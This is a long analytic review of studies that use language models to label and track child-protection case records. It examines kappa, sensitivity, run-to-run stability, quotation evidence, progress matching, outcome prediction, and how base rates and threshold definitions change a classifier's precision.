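| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.95 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b, most reasoning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

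Because half the records in each test have the label, these kappas are easy to turn into error counts. Suppose a program gives the label to a share q of the records. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. The formula for kappa then becomes:

κ = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × accuracy − 1

With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model had a kappa of 0.74 on domestic violence, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.87, or about 65 errors in 500 records. Its kappa was 0.96 on opioids (about 10 errors) and 0.93 on substance problems (17 or 18 errors). For firearms, the paper's abstract gives a kappa of 0.93 or above, but the text and table of results both give 0.89, which corresponds to 27 or 28 errors.

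#### Is a small model the best choice?

Qi and colleagues conclude that bigger models are not better and recommend the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning, but their results only partly support this. On domestic violence, the hardest label, the 32-billion-parameter model in standard mode made 37 or 38 errors, while the smaller model made 65. The larger model was also faster, taking 1.45 seconds per record compared with 4.24, because it wrote no reasoning. On the other three labels, the two models had almost the same kappa, and the larger one took about half the time or less.

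The paper estimates that the small model could label 250,000 records in 292 hours and that a 32-billion-parameter model would need at least 2,333 hours. At the speeds measured in standard mode, the large model would need just over 100 hours.

The small model's main advantage is that it runs on a cheaper graphics card. A team that already has a powerful workstation has little reason to choose the small model, especially since gpt-oss-20b matched or beat it on every label in less time. Based on this benchmark, reasoning helps most when an agency's hardware can only run a very small model.

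#### Fewer false alarms, more missed cases

The paper also reports sensitivity and specificity values that are inconsistent with its kappas. When the two classes are the same size, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model 0.93 for both on domestic violence, which would make its kappa 0.86 instead of 0.74. The same mismatch appears in all four tests, and it disappears if the paper divided each type of error by all 500 records instead of by the relevant 250. The model's true sensitivity and specificity on domestic violence would then be about 0.87 each.

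On that reading, the approximate numbers of errors on domestic violence are as follows.

| Qwen3 model | Mode | Missed, of 250 | False alarms, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Standard | 25 | 75 |
| 4 billion | Reasoning | 33 | 33 |
| 8 billion | Standard | 10 | 100 |
| 8 billion | Reasoning | 30 | 15 |
| 32 billion | Standard | 25 | 15 |
| 32 billion | Reasoning | 35 | 10 |

On the domestic violence label, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's kappa from 0.56 to 0.81. It removed about 85 false alarms, but the model also missed three times as many families with domestic violence as it did without reasoning. Sensitivity on this label fell for the 4-, 8-, 14- and 32-billion models, although Qi and colleagues write that reasoning maintained or improved sensitivity.

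Kappa treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad, so an agency that wants to find every family where there may be violence, and has staff to check the results, might prefer the version with the lower kappa. A benchmark for that purpose should report the two separately so that the agency can decide how many false alarms it will accept for each extra case found.

### Agreement with a word list

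Students assigned the domestic violence and substance labels after reading the summaries. But for opioids and firearms, Qi and colleagues took their positive and negative records from earlier dictionary searches for drug and gun terms. The scores on these two tests therefore partly measure how closely a language model's results match those of a word search.

The original dictionaries would score a perfect 1.00 on these tests even where they are wrong, so no language model could score higher than the method it might replace. Checks in the earlier studies found that about 3 percent of the opioid flags and 4 percent of the firearm flags were wrong. If the same rates hold in the benchmark, seven or eight of the 250 opioid positives and ten of the 250 firearm positives have the wrong label. A reader who made no mistakes would disagree with those labels and get a kappa of about 0.97 on opioids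 and 0.96 on firearms. The 0.98 that gpt-oss-20b reached on opioids is already at that limit, and a higher score would mean only that a model had reproduced more of the dictionary's mistakes.

Records that the dictionary wrongly marks as negative are harder to find. If a caseworker wrote that the father "keeps something under the bed for intruders", the dictionary would probably not detect a gun, and the record could enter the test as a negative. A model that recognised the hint would then be marked wrong. The main reason to use language models is to find guns that word lists miss, but such records are probably too rare for many to appear among 250 negatives, so the test provides almost no evidence on whether the models can find them.

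An easy remedy would be for two people to read every record on which a model and the dictionary disagree. For the 4-billion-parameter model on firearms, that is fewer than 30 summaries. The results for domestic violence and substance problems are better evidence of what the models can do, because people read and labelled those records.

### Identifying the substance

In a study of substance types published in March 2026, Perron and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on investigation records from 2013 to 2024 from one Midwestern state. A reviewer then checked about 900 records: 100 that the model had flagged for each of the seven substance categories, 100 in which it had found no substance problem, and 100 in which it had found a problem but not identified which substance.

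| Category | Precision | Quoted phrases that supported the label |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 100% | 99.3% |
| Opioids | 100% | 98.1% |
| Cannabis | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Stimulants | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| Sedatives | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Hallucinogens | 56.1% | 75.5% |
| Inhalants | 35.0% | 58.6% |

The five best-performing categories have distinctive vocabularies. "Heroin" and "methamphetamine" rarely refer to anything but the drugs, whereas "gas", "spray" and "paint" appear in descriptions of ordinary homes. Hallucinogens and inhalants are also rare in these families, which lowers precision further. Perron and colleagues advise leaving both labels out of analyses that need high precision.

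In one error, the model labelled a record as involving hallucinogens when the correct label was stimulants. The record contained the phrase "acid used to break down crack cocaine for injection". The prompt lists "acid" as a name for LSD, but the rest of the phrase shows that here it meant a chemical for dissolving crack.

The other record included the explanation that "tubes were for inhaling or snorting drugs". The model labelled it as inhalants, a category for substances such as glue, petrol and aerosols. The tubes were for cocaine and heroin, so the correct labels were stimulants and opioids. The model had classified the drugs by how they were taken instead of by type. The prompt may have contributed to this error, because its list of inhalant behaviour includes "sniffing" and "inhaling fumes to get high".

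A keyword list would have made both mistakes, but a language model is supposed to avoid them. The model recognised inhalant use when a father was found unconscious with a can of keyboard cleaner, so it did not lack the knowledge. A rule in the prompt might help, such as "choose inhalants only if the person breathed in fumes from a household or industrial product". A second prompt could also show the model its own quotation with the surrounding sentences and ask what "acid" means there. The study includes neither fix, and a team would need to test them on new records, since a rule written for two known errors will correct those two.

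### What the reviewer could not find

The precision figures depend on one person, who judged whether each of the model's positive answers was correct and whether the extracted phrases supported it. Accepting a plausible label with evidence attached is easier than reaching the same label without seeing the model's answer. The three clinicians who checked the coroners' reports for Osian and colleagues did not know the program's answers. The substance study would have been stronger with the same precaution and a second reader.

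Missed cases are a bigger gap. To look for them, the team searched the 100 records in which the model had found no substance problem for drug names, street terms and signs of use, before any human review. If the model missed a summary that described a mother as "not herself again, slurring and asleep at noon", the search might miss it too, because the summary might contain none of the listed words. The paper gives no recall figure from this check. Reading all 100 records in full would have taken perhaps a day, and finding no missed cases would have been good evidence that the model missed a substance problem in fewer than about 3 percent of such records.

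The study does not test whether the model misses one substance after finding another. Suppose a summary describes a father's drinking and a mother's methamphetamine use, and the model detects only stimulants. If the record is among the 100 chosen to check stimulants, the reviewer marks it correct. The study does not count the missed drinking, because it draws all its negatives for alcohol from summaries in which the model detected no substance.

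The paper's kappas of 0.94 to 1.00 for the five best categories add no evidence beyond the precision figures, because they follow exactly from those figures if all 200 negative records count as correct. For sedatives, 92 correct positives and 200 correct negatives out of 300 records give a kappa of 0.94, the published figure. With this design, a model that missed half of all parents who drink could still score 1.00 for alcohol.

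### Running the same records twice

Even at a low temperature setting, a generative model may label the same record differently on a second run. About 15,000 records happened to be in two batches of data, so Perron and colleagues could compare two runs with the same prompt and settings. They report agreement of 92.1 to 99.1 percent. The highest figure is for the first prompt, which asks about any substance problem. For the four substances with published results, agreement ranged from 92.1 percent for stimulants to 97.1 percent for alcohol and cannabis. (These percentages seem to count as disagreements the 136 records on which the first prompt gave different answers. Without those records, the range is 93.7 to 98.8 percent.)

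Percentages like these hide much of the instability, because most records don't mention any given drug and both runs correctly don't flag them. Looking only at the records that at least one run flagged reveals more of it.

| Substance | Flagged in both runs | Flagged in one run only | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | 4,258 | 91 | 2% |
| Alcohol | 2,272 | 89 | 4% |
| Opioids | 1,385 | 250 | 15% |
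| Stimulants | 1,647 | 484 | 23% |

Nearly a quarter of the records flagged for stimulants got that label in only one of the two runs. The paper does not explain why the stimulant label was so much less stable than the cannabis label. One possible reason is that the prompt also asks the model to judge whether someone has misused a prescription stimulant.

The model is less reliable at finding stimulant and opioid use than its near-perfect precision suggests. An average run flagged about 1,889 records for stimulants (1,647 plus half of 484), while the two runs together flagged 2,131. If 99 percent of the flags are correct, as in the reviewed sample, nearly all of the 2,131 records involve stimulants, and an average run found at most about 89 percent of the records that should be flagged. The same calculation for opioids gives at most 92 percent. True recall could be much lower, since both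 runs may have missed some of the same records.

Differences between runs matter fairly little for a study of past cases, since the totals would probably be similar and a researcher could average several runs. But a caseworker looking at one family would find it odd if a stimulant label disappeared overnight when nobody had changed the record. An agency could run each record two or three times and keep any label that appears at least once. With precision this high, that should find more true cases while adding few false ones, though it would be a bad idea for inhalants, where most flags are already wrong.

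### Quotations as evidence

The model supplied 1,412 quotations for the flagged records that the reviewer checked. A simple text search found 92.8 percent of them word for word in the summaries. According to Perron and colleagues, the rest, about 100, were slight rewordings that kept the meaning. This is reassuring for anyone worried that the model invents evidence, but an agency should still run the same search on every answer and reject any quotation that isn't in the record, because caseworkers may copy a phrase into a court report, where even a slight rewording would matter.

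A quotation can match the record exactly and still not support the label. The reviewer judged 90.5 percent of the quotations to be valid support. The phrase about acid and crack cocaine was copied exactly from the record but supported a different label from the one the model assigned. A text search cannot catch this mistake, but a reader with basic knowledge of drugs would see it in seconds. The main benefit of asking for quotations is that the reader can reject many wrong labels without opening the file.

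The prompt specified brief phrases instead of whole sentences, which makes checking harder. If the screen displayed only "acid", nobody could tell whether it meant LSD. "Heroin" might come from "no sign of heroin" or from a sentence about an uncle who lives elsewhere. The software could find the quotation in the summary and display the sentences on either side.

Quotations help staff catch false alarms but not missed cases. When the model answers "Absent", it has nothing to quote, so a wrong "Absent" looks just like a right one. Staff who check quotations will remove false alarms and may come to trust the system more, even though it still misses the same cases. To find those cases, someone has to read a sample of the summaries that the model marked "Absent".

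### Labels that call for judgement

A drug test result is fairly simple to find in a summary, but a parent's cooperation with social workers is harder to judge because one report may describe missed appointments in spring and steady attendance by autumn. Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, tested the label for parental cooperation on reports from the canton of Zurich, where a child's assigned social worker reports to the authorities about every two years.

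The researchers prompted the model to assess the mother and the father separately, weigh conflicting evidence and decide whether cooperation had emerged over time. Non-cooperation included ignoring professional advice, missing agreed appointments and being under a formal legal instruction to comply. Two social work experts independently labelled 100 reports and then resolved their disagreements.

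Model size affected accuracy more for parental non-cooperation than for most of the Michigan labels. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right in 80 percent of cases, the 32-billion model in 84 percent and a model with more than 200 billion parameters in 89 percent, with a kappa of 0.76. The largest model needed 45 seconds per report and a server with 192 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than most agencies have. The experts had found 68 instances of non-cooperation across the two parents. The model found 60 of these and added 14 that the experts had not identified, so about one in five of the parents it labelled uncooperative were mislabelled by the experts' standard.

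The 89 percent accuracy also depends on a simplified set of labels. The original scheme had three: lack of cooperation, cooperation, and no evidence. The experts had trouble separating the last two, so the team merged them, and a parent praised in a report now gets the same label as one who is barely mentioned. With all three labels, accuracy was 78 percent.

Accuracy was higher for mothers (93 percent) than for fathers (85 percent), and the experts also agreed more about mothers (kappa 0.71 against 0.65). Stoll and colleagues suggest that social workers write less about fathers and in cruder terms. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the difference is 15 errors for fathers against 7 for mothers, and the smallest model did slightly better on fathers.

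These results also show why claims that a model outperforms human reviewers need care. The largest model agreed with the final labels more closely (kappa 0.76) than the two experts had agreed with each other. But each expert's own first answers matched the final labels better than the model did, at 0.88 and 0.80. The experts had an advantage because they had helped to settle those labels, so a fair comparison would need another expert who had played no part in settling them.

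The same caution applies to a 2025 study by Stoll, Wehrli and Lätsch, which used language models to sort child maltreatment into types. Lukmanjaya and colleagues summarise the result as 10 percent better than human reviewers, and Perron and colleagues say the model exceeded the reviewers' agreement with one another. Neither summary gives the underlying scores or makes clear whether "10 percent" means ten percentage points. If the comparison was with agreement between reviewers, we should expect a good model to score higher, because agreement between two reviewers does not limit how high a model can score.

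Larger commercial models can also apply maltreatment labels too broadly. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) tests whether models can detect mental health crises and safety risks in clinician-labelled text. When OpenAI's GPT-5 reported ongoing child abuse or endangerment, it was right only 54 percent of the time. In one example of past harm, a child of about 11 or 12 had sexually harassed a seven-year-old. The clinicians labelled this as sexual harassment because they reserved "child abuse" for cases with evidence of an adult perpetrator or an imbalance of power. GPT-5 applied both labels. A child protection agency might well want to know about the seven-year-old whichever label applies, so it would need a definition that covers harm by other children before it could judge whether the model was wrong.

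## Following the progress of open cases from case notes

A classifier can label an investigation summary from that text alone, but to judge whether a family is making progress, a caseworker has to compare this week's note with last autumn's and with the goals the family agreed to. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* that each note records a single encounter, so it takes a sequence of them to show whether a housing crisis is settling or a referral led to anything.

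A program that tracks a case's progress from its notes has to work out which goal a note relates to, who did what, and whether the event was a step forward or a setback. This may depend on something a worker wrote three months earlier, or on information that nobody recorded.

### What silence in the notes can mean

Suppose a father agrees to attend eight sessions of a course, and the notes mention only the first three. He may have dropped out, or he may have finished the course while the worker was busy with the family's eviction and didn't record it.

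Recording rules reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it, because most of a family's progress happens when no worker is there. Ontario regulations require child protection agencies to record a family's plan and the steps taken to carry it out, and to reassess the risk at least every six months. The Government of the Northwest Territories tells workers to record every contact at the time or shortly afterwards.

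Language models also often miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of medical consultations, paired with notes that contained one deliberate error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models scored the faulty note below the correct version 79 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the setup of the check. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50 to 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Rewording the question didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive version of this method found only 37 percent of the incomplete notes.

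An agency could adapt the method by turning each goal into a list of expected events, such as eight course sessions with dates, and having the model look for each one. However, Fox and colleagues had a transcript showing what had happened, and an agency has none. The model can report at most that nothing has been recorded since session three, and the worker then has to ask the father.

### Matching notes to goals in Toronto

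Moon and colleagues, working with the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, ran the main test of this task on child protection records. All 720 families in the study had left the service by June 2025, after 5 to 840 days. The team therefore tested a method for open cases only on closed ones.

An objective in a family's Service Plan might be for a child to grow up with parents who settle conflicts in a healthy way, and a matching activity might be for the father to learn to control his anger. The team ran the topic model BERTopic separately on the objectives, the activities and the case notes. The themes largely overlapped, so the notes broadly followed the subjects in the plans. But about three-quarters of the objectives used identical stock wording, so the team decided to match notes to activities, which name a person and a task for them.

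For the matching test, the researchers chose 100 families, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. They ran Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on their own computers. They gave it one note and one activity at a time, without the family's other notes, and used the prompt that asked for a summary and then a yes or no on progress.

The study's first author labelled all 6,031 notes by hand and took the unclear ones to two co-authors who worked at the agency. Nobody else labelled the notes independently, so we can't tell how closely two careful readers would have agreed. A low kappa could therefore reflect errors by the model or a task that is hard to label consistently.

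The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published agreement and error rates.

| Length of case | Kappa | Unrelated notes wrongly matched | Related notes missed | Notes matched by the reader | Notes matched by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 27% | 14% | 53% | 58% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32% | 14% | 56% | 63% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47% | 15% | 61% | 70% |
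| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38% | 13% | 45% | 60% |

Agreement was lower in longer cases, though it was slightly higher in the longest group than in the second-longest. Notes were about the same length in every group, so longer notes can't explain the difference. The model missed a similar share of related notes across groups. Its main error was matching notes unrelated to the goal. The rate of this error rose from 27 to 47 percent as cases got longer, before falling to 38 percent, although Moon and colleagues describe the increase as slight. About one match in five was wrong in the shortest cases, and about one in three in the longest.

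These errors would mislead a manager who compared cases. By the reader's labels, families in the longest cases had a smaller share of notes related to their goals than families in the shortest (45 against 53 percent). By the model's labels they had a slightly larger share (60 against 58 percent), so the cases that had drifted furthest from their plans would look as if they were on track. (*The Accuracy Trap* uses labels from the same model and a nearly identical prompt to give each family a risk score.)

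### Why the model made mistakes

Vague goals caused many of the false matches. If an activity was to "work toward enhancing their support system", the model tended to match any note that mentioned support. Longer cases also involved more court hearings, access visits and referrals to other services, and the model often matched notes about these events even when the notes concerned a new problem not in the plan.

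The researchers had replaced names with general tags, which made the model's matches less accurate. When an activity required a particular parent to do something, the model matched notes in which anyone did it. The human reader could usually tell from pronouns and context who was meant. Family-role labels such as "FATHER", which Lukmanjaya and colleagues use for intake reports, might prevent some of these errors, but they would have to stay consistent across all of a family's notes.

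The matches the model missed often depended on local knowledge. One activity required a parent to use mental health services. The model did not match it to a note reporting that she was in hospital and had been "put on a Form 1", an Ontario form that allows a doctor to have someone held for psychiatric assessment. Adding a list of local abbreviations to the prompt might fix this.

An agency could also write clearer goals. The Government of the Northwest Territories' *CFS Standards and Procedure Manual* calls for "behaviourally specific goals". Both a caseworker and a program can check a goal such as "Dad attends all eight sessions by June" more easily than "Dad improves his coping skills".

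### One goal and three notes

In an invented example, a family's goal is "Dad to complete his anger management course and stay calm when he and Mum disagree." The model's answers illustrate the kinds of error the Toronto study found.

| Date | Case note | Model: progress? | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | "Dad has done three of eight sessions. Mum says he walked away from an argument on Sunday and came back calm." | Yes | Progress |
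| 2 April | "Mum's brother has started an anger management course. She asked for a leaflet for him." | Yes | Unrelated |
| 6 May | "Dad cancelled our visit, the third in a row. Mum said everything was fine and hung up. Leo now sleeps at his gran's most nights." | No | Possible setback |

The first match is correct because the note records both attendance and a change in behaviour. The second is superficial because the note mentions the right course but a different man. The third note doesn't mention anger or the course, so "no" is a reasonable answer to the question the model received. But a social worker who remembered what happened in March would wonder why the father was avoiding her and why Leo had moved out.

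A screen that counted the answers would show progress in two notes out of three. The "no" for 6 May would look the same as a "no" for a note about a dentist's appointment. To catch the change, the model would need the earlier notes and a wider choice of answers, such as "progress", "setback", "unclear" and "unrelated". It should also report that the notes contain no record of sessions four to eight.

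The Toronto labels have a similar weakness. The prompt was about progress, but the human labels recorded whether a note was relevant to an activity, and a note about a failure can be relevant too. In one family, a parent kept cancelling visits with a child who lived elsewhere. The first few cancellations looked harmless, and it became clear only after several more that the parent was not meeting a goal about parenting. The agency's experts agreed that the cancellations could count as relevant. A caseworker with an open case has to judge the first cancellation without the later notes that a reader of the closed file could use to relabel it.

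### When the answer depends on professional judgement

Some notes had no obvious right answer, even in hindsight. One plan required the agency to get two separated parents working with a family mediator. The parents argued so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them herself. A manager might not count this as work towards the goal, because mediation is not the caseworker's job. But it might count, because caseworkers often help in unofficial ways to build trust. The researchers were similarly unsure whether trying to book a place on a sobriety programme counts as progress when the goal is for the parent to attend one.

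A written rule could settle the sobriety question, for example by giving "referral made" and "parent attended" separate labels. The mediation question is harder because managers and caseworkers disagree about what the work is for. If the agency wrote one answer into the prompt, it would be taking a side, and caseworkers might reasonably object to a system that recorded their extra help as a lack of progress.

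Goals also go out of date. A planned activity might be for a parent to spend positive time with a child, but a parent who is later put under house arrest can't travel to visit. The caseworker turns to the new problem, and the notes stop matching the plan. In the longest cases, the share of notes related to the plan fell in their second half and recovered only briefly around the times when workers usually wrote new plans.

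The agency's co-authors suggested using such a drop to prompt workers to revisit a family's goals. This seems the most promising use in the study, because the program would only prompt a question that the worker could answer. But the drop was found in the hand labels, and this model's false matches could hide it. The team also used Llama to track themes such as mental health over the life of a case, but they relied on the hand labels to separate related from unrelated notes and only spot-checked the themes.

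Moon and colleagues conclude that these tools can follow progress in shorter, simpler cases but fail where the answer requires trained discretion, which is where practitioners would most want help. The first claim is a little generous, since the model mislabelled about one note in five even in the shortest cases. The second is plausible, but the evidence for what practitioners want comes from earlier research and the paper's co-authors at the agency, and no caseworker used the tool on a live case.

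### Would a newer model do better?

A current model would probably do better on the Toronto task, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is small. There seems to be no published test of this, but a recent study used hospital records, which also spread one person's story over hundreds of notes. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about patients' histories. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78 percent of the facts in the reference answers. Qwen 3.5 27B, which an agency could run on a powerful workstation, included about 74 percent.

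The errors were mostly omissions. In a sample of answers, the records supported 99 percent of the facts the models gave. But the models left out more when they had to combine information from several encounters, and recall fell by 10 to 20 percentage points depending on how they searched the record. They also found fewer facts about the course of a disease (67 percent) than about imaging (76 percent). The scores somewhat understate the models' performance, because a question can have more than one good answer. When Cahoon and colleagues accepted other valid answers to a subset of the questions, recall rose by 12 points on average, though the models still left things out.

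A stronger model would probably interpret "Form 1" correctly and distinguish Mum's brother from Dad. It could still miss a slow decline spread over ten notes, and no model can resolve a disagreement about what counts as progress.

Agencies will find it hard to use shared data to test whether a system can follow a case's progress, because long files are difficult to anonymise. Lin and colleagues have released 3,137 artificial notes on 87 invented clients, modelled on the records of an American housing support agency. Only 4.3 percent of the real clients with several notes had a close match among the invented clients, while 18.6 percent had one in an equally small sample of real clients. For clients with a single note, the figures were much closer, at 26.3 and 31.7 percent. The notes may be useful for building and debugging a system, but a good score on them would be weak evidence that it could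 follow real families.

### Predicting how a case ends

An agency that can follow a case may be tempted to predict its outcome. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested whether risk assessments or case notes could predict which children would return to their birth parents, using records on 277 families from an agency in the American Midwest. More than 80 percent of the children returned.

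The researchers used two common assessments: the AAPI, in which parents answer questions about their attitudes to raising children, and the NCFAS, in which caseworkers rate how well the family functions. They also used a topic model to reduce each family's notes to 19 numbers, one weight per topic. They trained classifiers on about 70 percent of the families in each dataset and tested them on the rest. The table gives results for one type of classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The counts are calculated from the published rates and dataset sizes.

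| Information used | Accuracy | Children who did not return: correctly predicted | Children who returned: wrongly predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPI scores | 86.4% | 1 of 6 | 1 of 38 |
| NCFAS scores | 80.6% | 1 of 11 | 3 of 56 |
| Both sets of scores | 82.5% | 0 of 7 | 0 of 33 |
| Case-note topics | 70.2% | 5 of 14 | 16 of 70 |
| Both sets of scores and topics | 80.0% | 0 of 7 | 1 of 33 |

The accuracy of 86.4 percent is not evidence of predictive skill, because predicting that every child would return would have scored the same. In the paper's main comparison, the AAPI model identified 16.7 percent of the children who did not return (one of six), and the topic model identified 35.7 percent (five of 14). These samples are too small to establish that topics work better. The topic model predicted that 21 of the 84 families in its test would not reunite. Picking 21 at random would have found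 three or four of the 14 on average, so finding five is hardly better than chance.

The models failed even though they had information from the end of each case, including the final assessment scores. One possible reason is that the people who supplied the scores had a stake in the result. Most parents want their children back, and the caseworkers belonged to a team whose job was to reunite families.

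Moon and colleagues (2024) conclude that neither the scores nor the notes are suitable for predicting outcomes. They recommend studying large numbers of notes together to understand the context of cases and caseworkers' work, such as calming disputes over visits or finding a family a stove. They warn that a note contains one worker's perspective. When workers drove children to see their parents, some wrote about the children's feelings and others only about the logistics. Workers also left out details during criminal investigations.

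These arguments are stronger evidence against prediction than the experiment is. Nineteen topic weights can't represent who did what or in which order, so the poor result is weak evidence about how a model given the full notes would perform. Such a model might well score higher, but the last notes in a file may contain the caseworker's own recommendation about whether the child should go home. A model that used this recommendation would look accurate in a test without giving the caseworker any new information.

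## Why test scores do not carry over to a live caseload

Most of the 277 families in the American Midwest study got their children back, so a program that predicted a return every time would have looked accurate. Agencies usually want to find much rarer problems, and a classifier looking for these can do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the families it flags.

### How the base rate changes precision

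Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93. It finds nine in ten of the records that should have a label, and it wrongly flags 7 percent of the records that should not. Its precision also depends on how common the label is. If r is recall, s is specificity and b is the base rate, the classifier correctly flags a share r × b of all records and wrongly flags a share (1 − s) × (1 − b). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

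precision = r × b / [r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b)]

The table applies this to 10,000 records at three base rates.

| Base rate | True cases | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 350 | 92.8% | 91.5% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 630 | 58.8% | 92.7% | 0.67 |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 686 | 20.8% | 92.9% | 0.32 |

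In all three rows, the classifier flags 90 percent of affected records and 7 percent of unaffected ones. At a base rate of 2 percent, 200 of the 10,000 records are affected, so it produces 180 correct flags and 686 false ones. Nearly four in five flags are therefore wrong, and the classifier still misses 20 affected records. Accuracy rises slightly as the base rate falls, even though a larger share of the flags are wrong.

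A flag still raises the chance that the label applies from 2 percent to about 21 percent. That may justify a second look at the file, but hardly a visit to the family. The classifier would need a specificity of 99.8 percent for nine in ten flags to be correct at this base rate and with the same recall. In the study by Perron and colleagues, only 35 percent of the inhalant flags were correct, partly because inhalant use is rare.

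### Why balanced test sets hide the problem

Many researchers test their models on equal numbers of records with and without the label, as Qi and colleagues did in Michigan. This stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the more common answer. It also saves labour, because if 2 percent of records have the label, a team would have to read about 12,500 randomly chosen records to find 250 that do.

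A balanced test is a fair way to compare two models, but its precision and kappa apply only to a caseload in which half the families have the problem. The invented classifier's kappa of 0.83 on the balanced test counts as "almost perfect" on the usual scale, but at a base rate of 2 percent its kappa drops to 0.32, which is below "moderate". Qi and colleagues warn that their kappas are not comparable with those from earlier studies, which used the natural mix of cases.

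Balanced tests also contain too few negative records to measure specificity precisely enough. If a model raises no false alarms on 250 negatives, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. On 10,000 live records with 200 true cases, that rate would produce about 118 false alarms. With a recall of 0.90, precision could then be as low as 60 percent, compared with 100 percent in the test.

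### The size of a real caseload

South Australia's child protection department receives about 87,000 reports of concern in an average year. Lukmanjaya and colleagues count 608,725 between 2018 and 2025, of which 42.5 percent met the department's threshold for child protection. The workload has grown since. South Australia Department for Child Protection's *Reporting and statistics* gives 105,869 reports for 2025–26, or about 290 a day. (The department usually groups reports about the same child within six weeks and counts them once.)

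If a label applied to 2 percent of those reports, the hypothetical classifier would raise about 25 flags a day, 20 of them false. It would also miss about 210 true cases a year.

Base rates can change quickly. In South Australia, 52 percent of reports met the threshold in 2019–20, but only 34 percent did in 2025–26, because the number of reports rose by 40 percent while the number that met the threshold fell by 9 percent. If the invented classifier predicted which reports would meet the threshold, the share of its flags that were wrong would have risen from about 7 to 13 percent, even with the same recall and specificity.

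We can't tell from the counts alone whether people began to report less serious concerns or staff began to apply a stricter standard. If staff applied a stricter standard, the label's meaning would have changed, and a classifier trained on the older decisions would keep applying the old standard.

### Meeting the threshold is not proof of harm

A report meets the threshold when the South Australia Department for Child Protection decides that it calls for further assessment or a response under the department's policy and regulations. The department also encourages staff to apply professional judgement to each case in context. The decision therefore depends on the law, local policy and the person who makes it, as well as on what happened to the child.

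The legal wording differs between Australian states. New South Wales refers to "significant harm" and Queensland to "unacceptable risk of harm". Cox, Bromfield and Bromley, in *Key legislative definitions for child protection intake*, describe a case in which a violent partner has harmed the children, the police have charged him and the other parent is acting to protect them. Staff could reasonably decide that this family doesn't need a child protection response, because a capable parent is already protecting the children. A classifier that flagged the report for violence would identify the violence correctly but still make the wrong decision about the family.

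Later decisions come closer to establishing what happened. According to AIHW's *The process of determining child maltreatment*, which gives Australia's official national figures, the agency records a case as substantiated if an investigation concludes that there is reasonable cause to believe someone has maltreated the child or may do so. SACOSS's *South Australia's Child Protection Services* (2025) traces the cases that met the threshold in 2023–24 through the later stages. The table compares its counts with the 98,931 reports the department received that year, and shows how precise the invented classifier would be if each decision in turn were treated as the truth.

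| What counts as a true case | Reports | Share of all reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the threshold | 39,930 | 40% | 90% |
| Department investigated | 12,238 | 12% | 64% |
| Department substantiated | 3,521 | 4% | 32% |

A developer could therefore advertise very different figures for equally good classifiers by changing the definition of success. Substantiation is the strictest of the three, but it leaves out children whom nobody investigated. The department did not investigate 27,692 of the reports that met the threshold. It responded in other ways, such as referring the family to a support service. Some of those children may have suffered harm, and a developer who labels them all "no" would teach the classifier to ignore similar children.

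The intake reports that Lukmanjaya and colleagues used include a section that gives the department's decision and the reasons for it. A classifier tested on whole reports could score very well by finding the answer in that section, which nobody has written yet when a new report needs to be classified.

### Choosing when to raise an alert

An agency that lowers its classifier's cut-off, or alert threshold, finds more of the children who need help but brings unnecessary scrutiny to more families. The best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If c_miss is the cost of a missed case and c_false the cost of a false alarm, then for each record:

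expected cost = c_miss × b × (1 − r) + c_false × (1 − b) × (1 − s)

The next table uses 10,000 invented records with 200 true cases. A false alarm always carries a penalty of 1, while a missed case carries a penalty of either 10 or 50.

| Cut-off | Recall | Specificity | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 6 | 1,960 | 2,020 | 2,260 |
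| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 20 | 686 | 886 | **1,686** |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 60 | 98 | **698** | 3,098 |

Of these cut-offs, 0.8 is the best if a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but 0.5 is better if a missed case is 50 times as bad.

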